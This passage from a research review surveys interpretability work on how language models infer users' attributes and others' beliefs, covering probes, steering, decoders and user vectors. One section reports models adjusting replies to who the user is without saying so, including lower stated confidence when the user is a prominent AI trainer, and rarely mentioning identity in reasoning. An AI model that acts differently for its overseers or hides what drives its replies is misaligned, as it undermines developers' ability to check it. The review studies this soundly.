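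Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probe's weights to steer the models. When they pushed the activations towards the user's stated identity, the user's own group became the most likely completion of "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for other attributes) in more than 77 percent of conversations, despite the clashing topics. For users who had stated no identity, they pushed the activations towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

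This design avoids one weakness of the dashboard study. A word counter trained only on introductions could not connect miso soup with Asian users, so the connection must come from the language model. But the language model may have connected miso soup only with Asia, not with the person asking about it. The probes also worked less well outside their training material. On Llama and Gemma, their predictions drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations with users who had never mentioned their age.

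### The user or the user's words

When someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", a probe for socioeconomic status classifies them as wealthy. The network may represent the writer as wealthy, or the probe may be responding to the name of an expensive car. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe this as the question of whether the network contains "a world model or a word model".

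Viégas and Wattenberg tested the probe by changing who owned the car. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated this for a list of brands from Kia upwards. If the probe responds only to the brand, its estimate of the user's status should rise equally with price in both sentences, but if it also responds to who owns the car, the estimate should rise much more when the owner is the user. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car" as an intermediate case, since a rich father is some evidence about his child's status. They took the results to show that the network forms a model of the user.

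The comparison is well designed because the brand name alone can't explain a difference between the sentences. But it covers only one attribute and a very simple kind of sentence. The accuracy scores cover all four attributes, so they need a separate check.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem with probes for grammar. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may work by detecting the word.

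In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured the text floor, the accuracy that wording alone allows, for the dashboard probes. He trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs, and runs of two to four characters in the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. The table compares this classifier's accuracy on held-out conversations with that of the published probes. The last column shows the floor when the classifier is trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote and tested on those that LLaMa2Chat wrote.

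| Attribute | Chance | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor across writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A baseline that counts words and characters predicts the user's attributes about as well as probes that read the activations of a 13-billion-parameter network. Every reading probe scores within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores slightly below the baseline. Using only the user's side of the conversation, the baseline scores from 0.91 to 0.98. This is unsurprising, because the writers had instructions to make the attribute show.

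The drop in the last column suggests that part of what the classifier learned was the style of the model that wrote the conversation. The published probes were trained on conversations from both models together, so there is no matching figure for them.

Garg also expresses a probe's score as a share of the headroom, the gap between the floor and a perfect score:

share = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

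For gender, the reading probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the gap between 0.92 and perfect accuracy. But when the gap is only a few points wide, a one-point change in accuracy changes this share a lot, so comparing the raw accuracies is a better guide.

Some probes do much better than a word-counting baseline. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using sentences about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on Spanish-English translations. Those probes scored 0.97, while Garg's word counter, trained and tested the same way, scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The activations in that case clearly hold information that the wording of the training examples doesn't supply.

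Chen and colleagues offered a partial answer to the objection. Their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would rise with depth even if the network brought in only traces of individual words, because the activations at the last token contain little besides that token in the earliest layers, and later layers add information from the rest of the conversation.

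So the accuracy scores don't establish whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. A network would score about 0.98 on these conversations whether or not it worked out each user's age. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need conversations in which the words don't reveal the attribute.

The Reddit result comes closer to this, since nobody wrote those comments to display a gender. The probe was trained on synthetic text but scored 0.85 on these human comments, which is the best evidence in the dashboard study that it detects more than the habits of two chatbots. But people on Reddit also mention husbands and wives, which can reveal their gender, and without a text-only baseline for the comments it is hard to say how much of the 0.85 a classifier that only counts words would match.

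### Conversations that real people wrote

Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the dashboard objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and asked for studies of real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) studied about 34,500 real English conversations from two collections in which some 2,700 people had chatted with language models and reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes.

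The probes did much worse. They beat simple baselines in some later layers, but with all groups included, their best scores were around 40 out of 100 on macro F1, which weights small and large groups equally. With only two groups of equal size, where guessing scores about 50, their best scores were around 70. The user's English proficiency, which is visible in the writing, was the easiest attribute to recover.

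The researchers also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to name the users' attributes. It did better than always picking the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The models in this study are newer than LLaMa2Chat, so the low scores are most likely due to the conversations. Real people asking about cafés or job applications often reveal little about their age or schooling.

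The study also tested whether these attributes affect the advice models give. The researchers appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to each conversation and compared the answers. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, though individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation affected the recommended salary more than the user's group did. For Gemma, recommendations differed by an average of $1,483 between two users from the same group who discussed the same topic. The difference was $25 larger if the users came from different groups, and $194 larger if they came from the same group but discussed different topics.

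A model can treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to which group, if the groups tend to discuss different topics. Conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, and younger users search for jobs more often, so younger users received slightly lower recommendations.

This is evidence against the idea that models routinely infer standard demographic categories and base their advice on them, but weaker evidence against user models in general. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary and talk of tight budgets lowered it. The model may have inferred the user's wealth, or expensive words may simply have made larger numbers more likely.

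### How far steering answers the objection

Steering, unlike Garg's method, tests whether the network uses what the probe finds. Adding a probe's direction changed the replies in the expected way for all four attributes. If the direction had no connection to how the network writes its replies, adding it would have left them unchanged or turned them into nonsense. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call such representations "causal" because they can be used to control a model's output predictably.

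This is real evidence, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, and GPT-4 compared two replies that had been steered in opposite directions. Any direction that made one reply sound more expensive than the other would have passed the test for status. A direction that represents wealth in general, rather than the user's status, would do that, and it would also make the model recommend more expensive cars.

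Some of the replies are harder to explain this way. The explanation of DNA became simpler, although DNA has nothing to do with the user's schooling, and the formal greeting is also a way of treating the person addressed. However, a direction for simple or formal language might have produced both. A variant of the Rolls-Royce test could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could steer the model towards "upper class" and have the user ask which car their friend George should buy. If the direction represents the user's own wealth, the recommendations for George should change much less than those for the user would.

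The later steering results are similarly ambiguous. Neplenbroek and colleagues judged success partly by whether the model completed a sentence with the name of the right group. When they steered too strongly, the answer broke down into only the group's name. A direction that mainly makes the word "female" more likely would also produce these results.

Steering shows how a direction can affect the reply when someone intervenes on it, which may not be how it affects an ordinary conversation. In their 2024 talk, Viégas and Wattenberg drew two routes from the user's text to the reply, one through a user model and one through simple word associations. Steering shows that changing the user model can change the reply, but word associations might still have most of the influence when nobody intervenes. The failed attempt to steer towards "no information" is consistent with this, because stereotypes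 still affected the answers. The failure could also mean that the probe had learned a poor direction for "no information".

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested how a user's writing style affects models' responses, without using steering. GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with features that linguists find more often in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and one with features more common in men's. Across four models, the first style tended to produce plainer text, and the models' copying of the user's style explained only part of the difference. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name had no such effect.

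Van Koevering and Field found that one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, encoded names and writing style in nearly the same place, and they suggest that models may treat style as a proxy for gender. But writing style changed the replies, while signing the request with a woman's name did not. If an inferred gender had changed the replies, the name should have changed them too, unless it was too weak a cue.

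## What the model itself takes the user to be

Chen and colleagues' dashboard sometimes described a user incorrectly while correctly showing how the chatbot was treating them, so accuracy about the user is a poor standard for judging such a tool.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, therefore has a different target, called the revealed belief. This is what the model takes the user to be, as shown by its answers to follow-up questions. In the paper's example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. Asked about "the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the answers would have fitted Japan. The replies show that the model takes the user to be French, even though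 the user might be a Canadian on holiday.

"Belief" here means only a pattern in the replies. To measure it, the researchers take a conversation x and add a follow-up question z whose answer depends on the attribute, such as "Where can I go to renew my driver's license?" A second language model, the judge, reads the reply and picks the nationality that it assumes, or "none of the above". The researchers do this several times and average the results:

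revealed belief(x) = average of judge(reply to x + z)

The follow-up can create the belief it is meant to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Averaging over many follow-ups doesn't help if they all bias the result in the same direction.

### Consistency and control

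Suppose a tool reads a user attribute from the activations h. Choi and colleagues test it in two ways. The first is consistency, which asks whether the reading matches the revealed belief:

consistency = how often reading(h) = revealed belief(x)

A tool could pass this test by reading something that merely goes along with the belief. If French users often mention cheese, a cheese detector would agree with the revealed belief fairly often, although removing "cheese" from the activations might not change any reply about driving licences. So the researchers also change the activations from h to h′, until the tool reads a chosen target such as "Lebanese", and check whether the replies change too:

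control = how often revealed belief(x, with h′ in place of h) = target

They also measure decoder-control alignment, which is how often the reading of h′ matches the revealed belief under h′, regardless of the edit's target. If an edit aimed at "Lebanese" leaves both the reading and the replies at "Swiss", the edit has failed to control the model, but the tool's reading is still correct.

Choi and colleagues accept that a tool could pass all these tests without having found the model's "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that the phrase refers to anything well defined. This hardly matters for predicting replies.

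### Training a decoder on imaginary users

The researchers generated many conversations in which the revealed belief was known. They listed 80 attributes, from gender to exercise frequency, with 3 to 20 values each. They then generated system prompts (instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts) for each value, and questions whose answers should depend on the attribute. In one example, the system prompt reads "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month," and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

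Llama wrote two replies to each pair of prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The researchers kept a pair only if the intended value scored highest and also scored higher than it did for the same question with an empty system prompt. They needed the second condition because the model may assume the intended value by default. If, to use invented numbers, the judge scored "American" at 0.60 after a system prompt about an American user and 0.62 after an empty one, the reply wouldn't show that the model had used the information in the prompt.

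This filter kept about a fifth of the pairs for Llama 3.1 8B (78,964 of 399,232) and about a quarter for the 70B version (109,514 of 421,632). Many of the rejected prompts were probably poor, but the decoder learned from cases in which the attribute visibly affected the reply, and its scores on filtered data apply only to such cases.

The decoder follows a method called LatentQA, in which a language model is trained to answer natural-language questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, and its input is a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with activations recorded from the model under study, then fine-tune the decoder to answer correctly. A probe reports only the attribute it was trained on, but a decoder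 can be asked about attributes absent from its training data. To test this, Choi and colleagues held out six attributes, including gender, age group and marital status.

They recorded activations only over the user's question, not the system prompt. This avoids much of the text-floor problem that affected the dashboard's probes. The question about calories is the same for people who exercise daily and people who never do, so a classifier that saw only its wording would have almost no information to distinguish them. But the network carries information forward from earlier text, so the decoder could be detecting a trace of the system prompt's wording at the word "calories" rather than a conclusion about the user.

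### Results on real conversations

For a more realistic test, Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. Revealed beliefs were much harder to measure in these chats, because they contain only faint hints about the user, which the follow-up questions tended to outweigh. The researchers found only two follow-ups that worked, a request for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and a request for an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only on the 8B model. They kept the conversations in which both follow-ups gave the same answer.

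On the 8B model, the decoder's reading matched the gender in the survey 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the model's answer when asked directly. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73 percent of the time, so it follows the model's guesses more closely than the survey answers. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on survey answers from the same collection.

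The probe's failure shows the problem with training on users' true attributes. Suppose a woman asks about car engines and the model takes her to be a man. Training on her survey answer rewards the probe for correcting this mistake, using whatever else in the activations suggests a woman. But a researcher needs to see the mistake to understand the model's next reply.

Whether 73 percent is a good score depends on how unevenly the model's revealed beliefs were split between men and women. If the model took two-thirds of these users for men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 67 percent. The comparison with the probe is stronger evidence because the split was the same for both.

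For the 70B model, Choi and colleagues could compare results only with the survey, not with revealed beliefs. The decoder scored 0.47, asking the model in free form scored 0.26, and asking with multiple-choice options scored 0.06. They suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. Two models and one attribute are thin evidence for that, but the 0.06 is strikingly low. Refusals can't explain it, because the researchers read off which option the model favoured. The model must have nearly always favoured an option that few participants fitted, most likely "non-binary". The decoder's 0.47 is also weak, since always answering "male" would do as well if the participants were about half men and half women.

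Asking directly worked well for less sensitive attributes. When users described their lives without naming their country, job or religion, asking Llama 8B in free form gave better results than a decoder that had not been trained on those attributes.

Another difficulty is that any decoder of this kind is a full language model, with the same knowledge and stereotypes as the model it reads. If the activations contain a trace of "car engines", the decoder might infer "male" itself. This would match the revealed belief, because the model being read makes the same inference when a follow-up prompts it to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) names this as the most worrying possibility for its own, similar tool. A simple linear probe has much less capacity to make such inferences itself.

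### Why one layer is enough to read but not to control

Choi and colleagues tested whether they could control what Llama writes by using the decoder to edit its activations. If a user's description suggests Switzerland and the target is Lebanon, for example, GPT-5.1 writes ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user. The researchers then adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each of which makes the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the edited activations back into Llama and check which country it writes in the infobox.

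They compared two decoders, one that reads Llama's activations at every layer and one that reads them only at layer 15, near the middle. Neither was clearly better at reading. With the all-layer decoder, Llama's replies moved to the target value for most pairs of values they tried. With the single-layer decoder, its own answer changed from the old value to the new one, but Llama's replies changed much less.

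Part of the explanation is probably that the network holds the same information in many places. A decoder needs to read only one of them. But as Llama writes the infobox, each layer draws on the same layer's record of the user's text. An edit at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers' record of Switzerland intact, and Llama has already used that record in computing the reply before the edit can have any effect.

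This can't be the full explanation. Choi and colleagues built a third decoder that reads the "keys" and "values" at every layer, which are the parts of the record that the model uses when processing later text. It read about as accurately as the other decoders but was as bad at controlling Llama as the single-layer one. The remaining possible cause is the editing procedure. Twenty steps of optimisation will find any change that makes the decoder answer "Lebanon", including changes that have no effect on Llama, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier misidentify an object.

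Decoders that read accurately don't always give good control, even with all layers. Choi and colleagues also trained decoders on an older, more general set of questions not focused specifically on users. These decoders read users' self-descriptions almost perfectly but gave much worse control than decoders trained on the user data. Similarly, in the dashboard study, the more accurate probes were worse for steering.

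The researchers then changed the model's representation of the user without using the decoder. They used a method that traces which neurons influence a given output, and hand-picked 14 neurons behind the answer "France", 26 behind "India" and 8 behind "South Korea". They turned these neurons up while Llama read the user's text, which in one case was "I can't start my day without a steaming bowl of kimchi jjigae". As they turned up each set, Llama became more likely to write the corresponding country in the infobox. The decoder's reading changed accordingly, although the decoder had not been trained on anything like this.

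The neuron edits are better evidence than the first kind of edit because the neurons came from a separate analysis of Llama, whereas an edit made by optimising the decoder's answers inherits the decoder's errors. The single-layer decoder also tracked the neuron edits as well as the all-layer one did, which fits the idea that it is weak at producing edits, not at reading them.

As with the dashboard's steering towards wealth, though, the neurons may represent France in general rather than the *user's* country. Adding a second person to the conversation, as in the Rolls-Royce test, would help to tell which. If the user also describes a friend from abroad, turning up the neurons only on the words about the friend should change the friend's infobox much more than the user's.

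### User vectors

A decoder for a large model is another large model, which takes a lot of compute and is hard to inspect. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compresses what a model takes the user to be into a list of 128 numbers, called the user vector.

Their method begins by asking. They give the model a conversation and then multiple-choice questions about the user, in several wordings and with the options in rotated order, and average the probabilities it assigns to the options. They then take a copy of the same model and give it only the questions, without the conversation. The copy has no way of knowing who the user is, except through two small matrices, A and B:

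user vector = A × (activations at the end of the conversation)

copy's new activations = copy's activations + B × (user vector)

Training changes only A and B, and continues until the copy answers the questions as the original did. The information about the user that the copy needs must all pass through the 128 numbers, whereas the full activations have 32 times as many. Training therefore selects the information the model uses to answer questions about the user.

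Holmov and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to provoke misbehaviour. They chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender, continent and income. The other eight concern the user's manner and aims, such as how much the user trusts AI, or whether they want the truth or confirmation of what they already think.

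The user vector lost little of the information a linear probe could find in the full activations. Probes on the user vector scored between 0.66 and 0.68, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes on the full activations and about 0.32 for random vectors.

To steer from "male" to "female", the researchers took the average user vector of conversations in which the model had answered "female", subtracted the average for those in which it had answered "male", and used B to write the difference into the activations. They tried 86 such changes on each model, with 50 conversations per change. The table shows the share of the model's answers about the user that flipped under this steering, under steering computed from the full activations, and under a random push of the same size.

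| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random column is a baseline that the dashboard study's steering results lacked. On Qwen3, a random push flipped more than a quarter of the answers, so the 51 percent result is considerably weaker than it would look without the baseline.

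The advantage over the full activations is partly built in, because Holmov and colleagues trained B to change the answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then measured success with the same kind of question. They also give a few examples from open-ended writing, in which the protagonist of a story or a film recommendation changes. Steering the inferred intent also affected how often Llama refused identically worded requests. The vector therefore affects more than multiple-choice answers, though the thorough measurements are of those answers.

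The steering also wasn't very selective. On Llama, changing one attribute flipped the answers for the other twelve 37 percent of the time on average. Some of this may be reasonable, since a guess about income should affect a guess about education, but some of it is probably because the directions overlap for no good reason. If a reply changes after someone steers "income", they can't be sure that income caused the change.

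Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on explicit cues, imitating the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts*. They put a cue such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. Probes trained on these prompts scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar ones, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the task was to predict the model's own answers about the user and chance was 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 or above on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues.

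Holmov and colleagues conclude that declared and inferred attributes may be represented quite differently. That may be right, but the comparison changes two things at once. The explicit probes learned what the user had declared, while the natural test asked for the model's guess. A network might represent declared and guessed incomes in the same way, but the guessed ones much more weakly. Neither set of scores is compared with a text-only baseline. A classifier trained to predict the model's answers from word counts in the conversation might also do well, because the model's guesses presumably depend on the topic.

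Much of a model's representation of the user doesn't come from the user. User vectors from different conversations were very similar, and Holmov and colleagues interpret their average as a default user. In all three models, this default is a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and harmless intentions. Confidence is high only for the harmless intentions. A display that shows "male, European" may therefore reflect what the model assumes about every user.

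### Encoded but not reported

Holmov and colleagues rely on the model's answers to direct questions, a method that failed on Llama 70B. Their three smaller models usually answered, declining or failing to choose less than 5 percent of the time on average. But about a quarter of the answers differed from the model's most common answer to the same question across different wordings and orders.

The blog post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 28 layers, could separate four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). When the user changed partway through a conversation, the model adapted at once if the new user announced the change, and within one or two turns if not. But it was poor at explicitly acknowledging the user's age and at acting on it.

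The age groups may be easy to separate because the text differs between them, with nothing later in the network using the difference. If so, the model doesn't act on the user's age and has little to conceal. The dashboard's chatbot differs because steering showed that the gender it declined to guess could still affect its replies. Training a model to avoid guessing people's gender would produce that pattern.

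Larger models also adjust to the user without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models a user's name, job and email address, then set tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference, such as grading another answer. Well-known people in AI got slightly different results from ordinary users. After choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would really act that way when the user was one of these well-known people than when the user was ordinary. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Across the main experiments, the user's identity appeared in the written reasoning in 0.84 percent of 14,066 trials, although for these models the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning.

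These effects are small, and the researchers supplied the identities openly, so the models had little to infer. The study measured only replies and written reasoning, not activations. In tests of 24 models, Askell's name lowered that same confidence in 22 of them. Newer models tend to mention the user's identity less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned it in 64 percent of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception at 63 percent. A developer who only reads the reasoning would now miss most of these cases.

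Even a fluent self-report is hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread) points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from confabulation, in which the model makes up a plausible story. The study therefore inserts the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checks whether the model reports it, which it sometimes does. The difficulty of interpreting self-reports matters for work such as *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), in which models put their assumptions about the user into words.

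Researchers build decoders partly to avoid relying on self-reports. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a variant that first reduces the activations to a few active concepts from a learned list, then answers questions from those alone. It can reveal things that models hide or fail to report, such as secret hints in a prompt. An inspector can also check its answers against the active concepts. If the decoder answers "the user is a child" and no active concept relates to age, the answer is probably a guess.

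### A reply in Russian

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the clearest case of a frontier model apparently acting on an attribute it inferred about the user. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, a sleepless user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room and they were drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

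Anthropic examined the activations with a decoder that takes the activations for one token and writes a free description of them, without being asked about the user. At the word "next", before any mention of vodka, the description already mentioned Russian. At "sitting", the decoder wrote that this "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". A separate tool, which splits activations into individual features, showed a feature for Russia becoming active at "next" too. In five conversations, each with a different language, the decoder's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model first wrote in it.

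Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how such a decoder can learn without labels. One language model turns activations into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The process includes no question about Russia, so the decoder has no hint from which to guess. The researchers argue that this makes an unprompted description stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question.

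The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. "Russian" is a general theme, and it recurred across neighbouring tokens. The model also kept answering in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

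The early appearance of Russian made the researchers suspect the training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the user's message into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on these learns to detect the original language from signs of translation and answer in it. This explains the behaviour well, but it also makes it less certain that the model represented a *person* whose native language was Russian. It may have represented a text translated from Russian, which would be enough to fit the faulty examples. The researchers also did not report removing the Russian representation to see whether the reply returned to English, so the evidence that it caused the switch is circumstantial.

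### What an inspector can conclude

Suppose an inspector reads "female" from the 8B model's activations during a real conversation. At 73 percent consistency, about one such reading in four will disagree with how the model would answer the follow-ups. That is too unreliable to explain a particular reply, but it can be useful over many conversations. Assume that the model takes half of its users for women, that the decoder errs equally often in both directions, and that its errors have nothing to do with the replies. If the model gives some piece of advice 10 percentage points more often to users it takes for women, the inspector who sorts conversations by the decoder's reading will see a gap of

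10 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 4.6 points

The inspector would underestimate the difference by about half, but would find it given enough conversations.

With a control test as well, the inspector can conclude that changing these activations changes the replies. The inspector needs another test to conclude that they shaped the original reply, because the belief was revealed by a follow-up that the user never asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a follow-up lets a model draw new inferences from the whole conversation. For example, a request for an obituary forces Llama to choose a gender, though nothing earlier may have required one. The inspector would need to edit the activations behind the original reply, regenerate it, and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal size to the activations.

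A reading of "no information" doesn't support any conclusion, because the decoder may have missed the attribute. The user vector also covers only the 13 attributes its makers chose to ask about.

To check for sycophancy, the inspector would want to ask a decoder a more specific question, such as "Which answer does the user think is correct?" The decoder's format allows this question, and Choi and colleagues' definition of an attribute includes whether the user knows a particular fact. But their tests on real conversations cover traits like gender and age. A user's gender stays the same from one question to the next, but their belief about helium depends on what they have read or heard, and a model would have to represent that belief separately from its own answer.

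## How models represent what someone else believes

To act as a human simulator, a model has to represent a person's beliefs as well as attributes such as age. Most research on whether models represent beliefs uses the false-belief task, which psychologists also give to children. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. A reader who understands the second version should say that the pitcher contains almond milk but Noor thinks it contains oat milk.

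| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True of the pitcher? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

### Probing for Noor's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, many stories of this kind, each followed by one of the two statements. They recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

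Probes could accurately read the all-seeing reader's belief from many heads outside the first few layers. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. Some heads encoded both beliefs, so a single probe could identify which of the four rows of the table applied.

The 80 percent is better evidence than the dashboard's 98 percent. Noor believes each statement in one version and rejects it in the other, and each version has one statement she believes and one she rejects. A classifier that only adds up word counts should therefore score about 50 percent. To do better, it needs the combination of whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement fits the pitcher's final contents, and these heads supply it. Picking the best of about a thousand heads inflates the score somewhat, but luck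 alone wouldn't concentrate the accurate heads in the middle layers.

While the model answered questions about what the character believes, Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads that had given the best readings. They tried several directions, including random ones, and a joint direction worked best. It raises the probability that the character believes a statement and lowers the probability that the reader does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had two options. DeepSeek-7B is a second open chat model.

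| Model and steering | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, towards the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, away from the reader's belief | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, joint direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
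| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the real contents of the pitcher even when Noor couldn't have known them. Steering it away from the reader's belief improved its answers, but steering it towards Noor's had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reader's belief had been overriding Noor's.

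The last column matters most, because a model could get every unseen change right by always choosing the older contents, without tracking anybody's belief. Steering nearly doubled Mistral's score in that column but hardly changed DeepSeek's, for which a random direction did slightly better. The scores also imply that DeepSeek got exactly one of the two versions right in 46 percent of stories before steering and 61 percent afterwards. Since the right answer differs between the versions, a model that gets only one right has usually given the same answer to both. Steering therefore seems to have made DeepSeek choose the older contents more often without making it more sensitive to what the character saw. Mistral's results are the main support for the claim that these directions represent belief.

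Directions found with questions about belief also had some effect when the task was to predict what the character will do next. Mistral's score on both versions rose from 26 to 33 percent. The gain is small, but a direction that only favoured certain answers about milk probably wouldn't produce it.

### Rewording the story

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The reader's belief was generally readable from the first layers, while the character's belief appeared only in the middle ones. Probes for the character's belief were more accurate in larger models. Fine-tuning also raised their accuracy, especially in small models. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so it wasn't just a result of the probes having thousands of weights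 to fit.

They then changed the prompt in four ways that don't affect the right answer. Adding ten random tokens to the statement, or adding a second statement from another story, should make the task harder. Specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story, or stating what the character believed at the start, should make it easier.

The probes for the character's belief were sensitive to such changes. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, 2024), an earlier report on this work, found them sensitive even to changes that should help. The probes for the reader's belief were affected much less. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the representation of the reader's belief as rather stable, in contrast to that of other people's beliefs.

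The difference makes sense, because the model needs only the pitcher's latest state to represent the reader's belief, but to represent Noor's, it must also track what she saw and leave her belief unchanged if she missed something. A less accurate probe may mean that the model no longer represents Noor's belief, or that it now encodes the belief in a form the probe can't read. Either would be a problem for anyone inspecting real conversations, where users word things differently.

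### How a model looks up a belief

Probes show that some activations carry a character's belief, but not how the network computes it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in three larger models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of its simple stories, Bob grabs a bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs a cup and fills it with coffee. Both containers are opaque. The model must output what Carla believes the cup contains, or "unknown" if she can't know.

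The network solves this with what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. It stores a piece of information at an early word, along with a kind of address. When processing a later word requires the information, attention uses a matching copy of the address to find it. For Carla and the cup, this happens in four steps.

1. The network marks the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and it numbers the containers and the drinks in the same way. These marks, called ordering IDs, sit at the words for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.

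2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which also carries its own mark as the second drink. The activations at "coffee" now bind character, object and drink together. This shows up most clearly in layers 33 to 38.

3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network brings copies of their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the earlier word with matching marks and brings back "second drink", though not yet the word "coffee".

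4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and retrieves it as the answer.

Storing facts this way works well when the story comes before the question. The network can leave each fact where it occurred, with an address attached, and later retrieve only the facts the question requires.

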